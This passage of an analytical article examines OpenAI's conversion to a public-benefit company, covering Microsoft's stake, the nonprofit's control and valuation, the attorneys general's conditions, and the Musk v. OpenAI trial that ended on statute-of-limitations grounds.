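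Microsoft conceded its exclusive cloud rights, although OpenAI agreed to buy about $250 billion of computing from it, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Finalizes Shift to Public-Benefit Company as Microsoft Takes 27% Stake*. Microsoft's earlier contract excluded AGI, which Altman told Congress in 2023 was reserved for the nonprofit to govern. The new terms give Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including AGI models, Fortune (2025) reported. A full valuation of the exchange would have to include the value of that AGI access.

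Investors had pressed for the restructuring. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reports that those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could demand repayment with 9% interest if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. SoftBank made a further $22.5 billion conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). These conditions suggest that investors thought the nonprofit's rights were costing them something, though they may simply have wanted ordinary shares that were easier to value and sell.

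### Who controlled the business

OpenAI's December 2024 plan would also have taken control away from the nonprofit. The open letter "Not for Private Gain" objected that the nonprofit would get shares only in exchange for its financial interest, and so might receive nothing for control. It also argued that no price would be enough for control, and compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

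California law gives that argument some support. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), which the petitioners cited, an appeals court held that a charity set up to run a hospital could not spend its assets on medical clinics instead. OpenAI had planned for the nonprofit to fund health care, education and science, which do not obviously fit the purpose in its charter.

OpenAI decided in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control, which answered most of these objections and weakened the petitioners' comparison with the health-provider conversions of the 1990s. OpenAI argued that no conversion was taking place, and that the 1990s cases had relied on a statute that covers only health facilities.

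In an update that month, Not for Private Gain (2025) welcomed the change but noted that the mission would no longer come ahead of profit, as it had under the capped-profit company's operating agreement. Directors of a PBC must balance the two, and the nonprofit cannot change that duty by choosing the directors. If it dismissed directors for favoring profit, their replacements might feel obliged to make the same decision. OpenAI addressed part of this in its letter, which gave the nonprofit the power to remove directors at any time and a veto over changes to the mission or a sale of the company. The attorneys general later negotiated further conditions.

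Both sides relied on Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023 as evidence of whether the charity could use its formal powers. Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who left afterwards, testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it. She also described growing doubts about whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the business. The petitioners concluded that investors and staff would never let the board act against their financial interests.

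OpenAI pointed out that it then added five independent directors within months and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy. Microsoft had only a nonvoting observer on the board, who stayed out of discussions that might create a conflict, and it gave up the seat in July 2024.

Leff is right that the dismissal showed the board's legal power. However, much of the company's value lay in its employees, and no governance rule could stop them from leaving. A court applying the test of effective control would probably give more weight to how the new board later negotiated with Microsoft, including over the recapitalization.

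The events of November 2023 could also affect Microsoft's legal position. A critic quoted in California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* described the company as "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit". If that were proven, Microsoft might be a disqualified person. The five-year rule would then cover the recapitalization but not the $10 billion investment, which came earlier in 2023. An observer seat and pressure during a crisis probably aren't enough, because any important business partner can threaten to end the relationship.

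### What the nonprofit's stake was worth

Estimates of the nonprofit's worth rose quickly:

| Date | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $1 billion to $100 billion | Uncertainty among valuation experts |
| Late 2024 | $37.5 billion | Reported stake under the plan to end nonprofit control |
| February 2025 | $97.4 billion | Bid by Musk and other investors |
| October 2025 | About $130 billion | 26% of the shares at closing |
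| 31 December 2025 | About $167 billion | $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more |
| May 2026 | About $200 billion | Figure from Microsoft's lawyer at trial |

Transformer reported that the 2024 range was so wide because outsiders did not know what the nonprofit owned. The nonprofit's tax return listed no "controlled entities". Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law specialist at UCLA, took this to mean that the nonprofit was entitled to no more than half of future profits. With OpenAI valued at $157 billion, that would have limited the nonprofit's financial interest to $78.5 billion, excluding the value of its control.

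The petitioners wanted to treat Musk's bid as a minimum price. OpenAI called the bid a "sham" and said it was irrelevant because control was not changing hands. A hostile offer from a competitor is weak evidence of a fair price. The nonprofit ended up with a 26% stake, which was worth more than Musk had offered but was a smaller share of the company, since his bid was about 32% of the $300 billion valuation reported at the time. The nonprofit also kept control, which Musk's group would have taken.

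The nonprofit's final terms were better than those reported in 2024, which would have given it a $37.5 billion stake, then about 24% of OpenAI, without control. It got 26%, a warrant and the right to appoint the board. But most of the increase in the stake's dollar value came from the company's rising valuation rather than from a larger share.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports the most recently published figure, $167 billion, from the foundation's tax filing. That was the value at the end of 2025, an earlier date than the trial figure covers. OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). A 26% stake would then have been worth about $220 billion, although new investors may have diluted the foundation's share.

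The question of private benefit depends on the public good a charity does rather than the size of its holdings, so these sums don't settle it. The foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025. OpenAI would point instead to ChatGPT, which it offers for free and which more than 500 million people were using by May 2025.

### The experts at trial

Daniel Hemel, a tax law professor at New York University who testified for OpenAI, found that 92 of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries, Local News Matters reported. He called such affiliates "very much the norm" and gave Mozilla as an example, according to AIChief's *NYU Law Prof David Hemel Takes Expert Witness Stand*. He also cited the trust that runs a Pennsylvania school for underprivileged children and owns the much larger Hershey candy company. Most of the charities he examined had less control over their subsidiaries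 than OpenAI's nonprofit has.

Mozilla and Hershey are good answers to the objection that a charity isn't allowed to own a large business, but they don't show that OpenAI's nonprofit received a fair price. Hershey is the closer comparison because outside investors also own shares in it. But Milton Hershey gave his trust an existing business, whereas OpenAI's business grew out of the charity's own research.

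David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that in both 2023 and 2025 the nonprofit had given up significant value without adequately evaluating what it got in return. He based this opinion on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume. John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, objected that Schizer had no quantitative analysis to support some of his opinions.

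Coates's objection bears on how much the nonprofit lost, but less on Schizer's complaint about process, since a board can fail to evaluate a deal properly even if nobody knows the right price. OpenAI had promised in December 2024 that independent financial advisers would determine a fair valuation. Their work on the recapitalization would be the best test of Schizer's criticism, particularly if it put a value on the profits above the caps.

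Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, asked Schizer whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission, given its stake of about $200 billion. Schizer replied that OpenAI could have had more if the board had done its job. He was right on the law to reject the premise, because a charity is entitled to fair value for its assets no matter how rich it is.

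## Who could enforce the rules, and how the dispute ended

No court decided whether Schizer was right that the nonprofit had received too little for what it gave up. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the clearest power to pursue that question, but they had allowed the recapitalization months before he testified. That left the question to Musk, a donor whose right to sue was in doubt from the start.

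### What the attorneys general agreed to

Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, filed a brief in Musk's case in December 2024 but did not take his side. She told the court that she was reviewing whether OpenAI's plan fit the charity's purpose and whether its directors were meeting their duties.

In California, a private person needs the attorney general's permission, known as relator status, to sue over a charity in the state's name. Musk asked for it, and Attorney General Rob Bonta's office refused in April 2025. The office doubted that a suit led by Musk, who had just tried to buy OpenAI's assets, would serve the public. It left questions about OpenAI's tax status to the IRS. The refusal did not clear OpenAI, because the office was judging whether Musk was suitable to represent the state.

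Both officials finished their reviews in October 2025. OpenAI (2026) later told the court that they had approved the recapitalization, which slightly overstates what they did. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. In effect, they chose not to fight the deal in court, on certain conditions, which is different from finding that the nonprofit got a fair price.

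| Main condition | Bearing on private gain |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them | Helps OpenAI show that the charity has effective control |
| Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not sit on the PBC's board | Gives the charity some directors who owe nothing to the PBC's shareholders |
| On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission | Stops profit from outweighing the mission, but only on those subjects |
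| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model | None directly |
| OpenAI must give advance notice of significant changes in governance | Lets the state act before the charity loses further rights |

Of these conditions, the requirement for separate directors is probably the most useful against private gain. Someone who sits on both boards has to look after the PBC's shareholders even when the charity is bargaining with them. Two directors without that conflict could form a committee to approve such deals, although they would be a small minority on a board that had nine voting members in 2024. None of the conditions limits what Altman, Brockman or Microsoft can earn, or returns to the charity anything they had already received.

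### Musk's right to sue

On 29 November 2024 Musk asked a federal court in Oakland to block the restructuring, arguing in part that the attorneys general had not approved it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 but offered him an early trial, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She called his chances on the merits a "toss-up". Courthouse News reported that she found the founders' emails too weak to meet the "high burden" for an injunction, but rejected OpenAI's claim that there was "no evidence" of conditions on his gifts. She added that Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She thought the balance of fairness would favor Musk if his gifts had created a trust.

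In the same order, the judge let Musk sue as a donor to enforce the terms of his own gifts, but not on the nonprofit's behalf. She dismissed three derivative claims, in which any recovery would have gone to the nonprofit, and confirmed in May 2025 that he had no standing to bring them. His self-dealing claim under section 5233 was probably one of the three, since it was no longer in the case by January 2026.

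Losing the self-dealing claim was serious for Musk, because it was the closest of his claims to private inurement. Section 5233 allows a charity's directors and officers, among others, to sue, as well as anyone with relator status. Musk had left the board in 2018, and California had refused him relator status. The case continued without a claim that directly tested whether insiders' deals were fair.

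OpenAI (2025) asked the judge in October to decide the remaining claims without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. She refused on 15 January 2026, in a ruling that FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* reproduces. She relied partly on a 2005 California case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The university did not appoint anyone qualified, and the court let the donor sue.

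Musk had given about $38 million, partly through donor-advised funds. A sponsor legally owns the money in such a fund, and the donor only advises on where it goes. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore given up any legal interest. The judge disagreed, because Musk had advised the sponsors to give to OpenAI and they had done so. Although OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, she also applied California law to its charitable assets, as the petitioners had urged the attorney general to do.

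She left for trial the question of whether Musk had made his gifts on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. Neither condition concerns how much an insider may be paid.

The claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI breach its duties also survived. In a 2018 email, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He wrote that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

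In February 2022 Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft that would remove the nonprofit from formal control, partly "to mitigate private benefit risk". The plan is good evidence that OpenAI was worried about breaking the private benefit rule more than two years before Musk sued, but weak evidence that it had broken the rule. Separating a charity from a business can protect the charity's tax exemption, because the business's conduct is then less likely to count as the charity's own. However, a charity that gives up control should be paid for it.

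### Who would have received the money

On 16 January 2026, the day after that ruling, Musk told the court what he wanted if he won: more than $100 billion, paid to him. His expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, had calculated the sum in three steps:

1. Take the current value of the for-profit business.
2. Multiply it by the nonprofit's share of the business.
3. Multiply the result by the part of the nonprofit's value that came from Musk's contributions.

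For example, if the business is worth $500 billion and the nonprofit owns 26% of it, the nonprofit's stake is worth $130 billion. If half of that is due to Musk, he gets $65 billion.

This calculation was badly suited to a complaint about private gain because it measured what the charity had gained, not what insiders had taken from it. When Wazzan was asked in his deposition how much of the wrongful gain belonged to the OpenAI nonprofit, he answered, "All of it." He had not analyzed Altman's or Brockman's gains. If Musk, a former director of the charity, had won on these terms, he would have received much of its wealth.

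Musk changed course on 7 April, less than three weeks before jury selection. In *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies*, his lawyers said that he would seek nothing for himself. They asked the court to:

- order OpenAI to honor its founding commitments to safety and open research, with the court supervising future products, fundraising and transactions
- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both him and Brockman as officers of the business
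- make the two men hand their equity and other personal gains to the charity
- make Microsoft and others return what they had gained at the charity's expense
- undo the restructuring.

These requests fit the complaint much better, but three days later OpenAI objected that they came too late and lacked evidence. OpenAI was right about the evidence, since Musk's only damages expert had not valued the insiders' gains.

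OpenAI also argued that recovering money for the nonprofit amounted to a derivative claim, which the judge had already ruled out. This objection is less convincing. California's charitable trust statute lets a plaintiff with standing "enjoin, correct, obtain damages for" a breach, and the judge had found in January that Musk had standing under it. Money recovered for a breach of trust would naturally go back to the trust. OpenAI had a stronger argument against removing directors, since the California statute it cited reserves that power to directors, a minimum number of members and the attorney general.

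Musk's conduct made it harder for him to ask the court to undo the recapitalization. He had not tried to stop it in the weeks before it closed, and Schizer had said in his deposition that his concern was with earlier restructurings. In 2024 Musk had argued that OpenAI lacked approval from the attorneys general, but by March 2026 his lawyers wanted to keep the attorneys general's review out of the trial. Molo told the judge that the review had "nothing to do with the issues in the case".

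Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. The jury therefore did not have to decide whether Altman and Brockman had lied to him in 2017, although it heard much of the evidence.

Fortune (2026) reported that the judge planned to hear arguments about remedies herself in a second part of the trial. Wazzan traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what Musk gave. He was the first witness in the second part and had been testifying for an hour when the clerk announced that the jury had a verdict, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). After the verdict, the judge no longer needed to decide who should pay or who should receive the money.

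### The filing deadline

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Under California law, the time limit for suing starts when a plaintiff discovers the wrong or should have discovered it. Musk's claim was too late if he discovered the wrong, or should have, before the cut-off date, which is the filing date minus the time limit.

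| Claim | Filing date | Time limit | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 5 August 2024 | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Fraud (dropped before trial) | 5 August 2024 | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 5 August 2024 | 2 years, under the January ruling | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | 14 November 2024 | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

Microsoft's date is later, probably because Musk and his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who worked for him, added it as a defendant only in their amended complaint. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) reports that the verdict form used August 2021 for every claim against the other defendants, including unjust enrichment. That was more favorable to Musk by a year than the January ruling, but it made no difference to the result because if he knew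 enough before August 2021, he also knew enough before August 2022.

OpenAI listed many things that Musk knew by then. He testified that in 2017 he began to suspect he was being "swindled", and he stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million. Altman sent him a term sheet for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. Musk did not reply to either, but he later asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit business. Microsoft announced its first $1 billion investment in July 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

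Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and hidden the extent of the change. Altman and Brockman had reassured him after he became suspicious in 2017, and he kept paying the nonprofit's rent until September 2020. Altman told him in 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit". There is no evidence that Altman told him how high the caps were, or that substantially all of the nonprofit's intellectual property had moved to the company. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the profit caps.

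The caps formally stayed in place until October 2025, but the terms in the January ruling give his argument some support. Microsoft's three investments entitled it to up to $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion, which add up to the $92 billion the press had reported. But the $60 billion limit was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. Microsoft might never have reached a limit that grew that fast, and the nonprofit would have had to wait longer for its share.

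The rising limit also weakens the case that Microsoft gained from the recapitalization. After one increase, Microsoft's combined cap would have been $104 billion in October 2025, which is $31 billion less than its new shares were worth. Without the increase, the gap would have been $43 billion. If the increases compounded yearly, the cap would pass the shares' $135 billion value in January 2027.

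OpenAI had the stronger argument on timing, though. The limitations period can start once a plaintiff has good reason to investigate, even if he doesn't yet know the full extent of the wrong. Musk had such a reason almost a year before the cut-off, when he wrote that a company had captured his charity.

Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* explains that the jurors answered "yes" when the verdict form asked whether the charitable trust claim was too late, and "yes" again for the unjust enrichment claim. The form then told them to skip the remaining questions, so they did not decide whether a trust existed, whether anyone had breached it or whether Altman and Brockman had been unjustly enriched. Nor did they rule on OpenAI's defense that Musk's own misconduct should bar his claims.

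OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, nonetheless called the verdict "a substantive one" and said that the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". The jury rejected Musk's account of when he learned of the alleged wrong, but it made no finding about what OpenAI's insiders or investors received. Musk overstated the opposite case, insisting that the two men had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that the only question was when, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

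The deadline could not have barred a challenge to the recapitalization, which closed more than a year after Musk sued. But he had not built his case around it, so the exchange of the nonprofit's rights for shares, probably the largest transaction in the dispute, has never been tested in court.

### The appeal and the remaining deadlines

Musk said that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The advisory jury complicates an appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such a jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. Musk would be appealing the judge's own findings, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge on questions of fact. He would do better with a legal argument, for instance that the 2023 investment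 was a separate breach with its own deadline. Even a successful appeal would probably only get him another trial.

The timing of an appeal also depends on the rest of the lawsuit. Gonzalez Rogers had set aside Musk's antitrust, unfair competition and false advertising claims for a later phase, along with OpenAI's counterclaims against him. A party normally can't appeal until there is a final judgment on every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on the claims already decided. No appeals court ruling is publicly known.

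Musk's delay does not prevent the attorneys general or the IRS from acting. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so Bonta or a successor could challenge the 2019 transfer until about March 2029, unless the October 2025 agreement rules it out. The IRS generally has three years from the filing of a charity's return to tax an excess benefit, or six if the return did not disclose the transaction. Even the longer period has probably expired for equity granted in 2019. The foundation filed its 2025 return in 2026, so the IRS has until at least 2029 to examine what insiders received in the recapitalization. No enforcement action by the IRS or either attorney general over private gain at OpenAI is publicly known.
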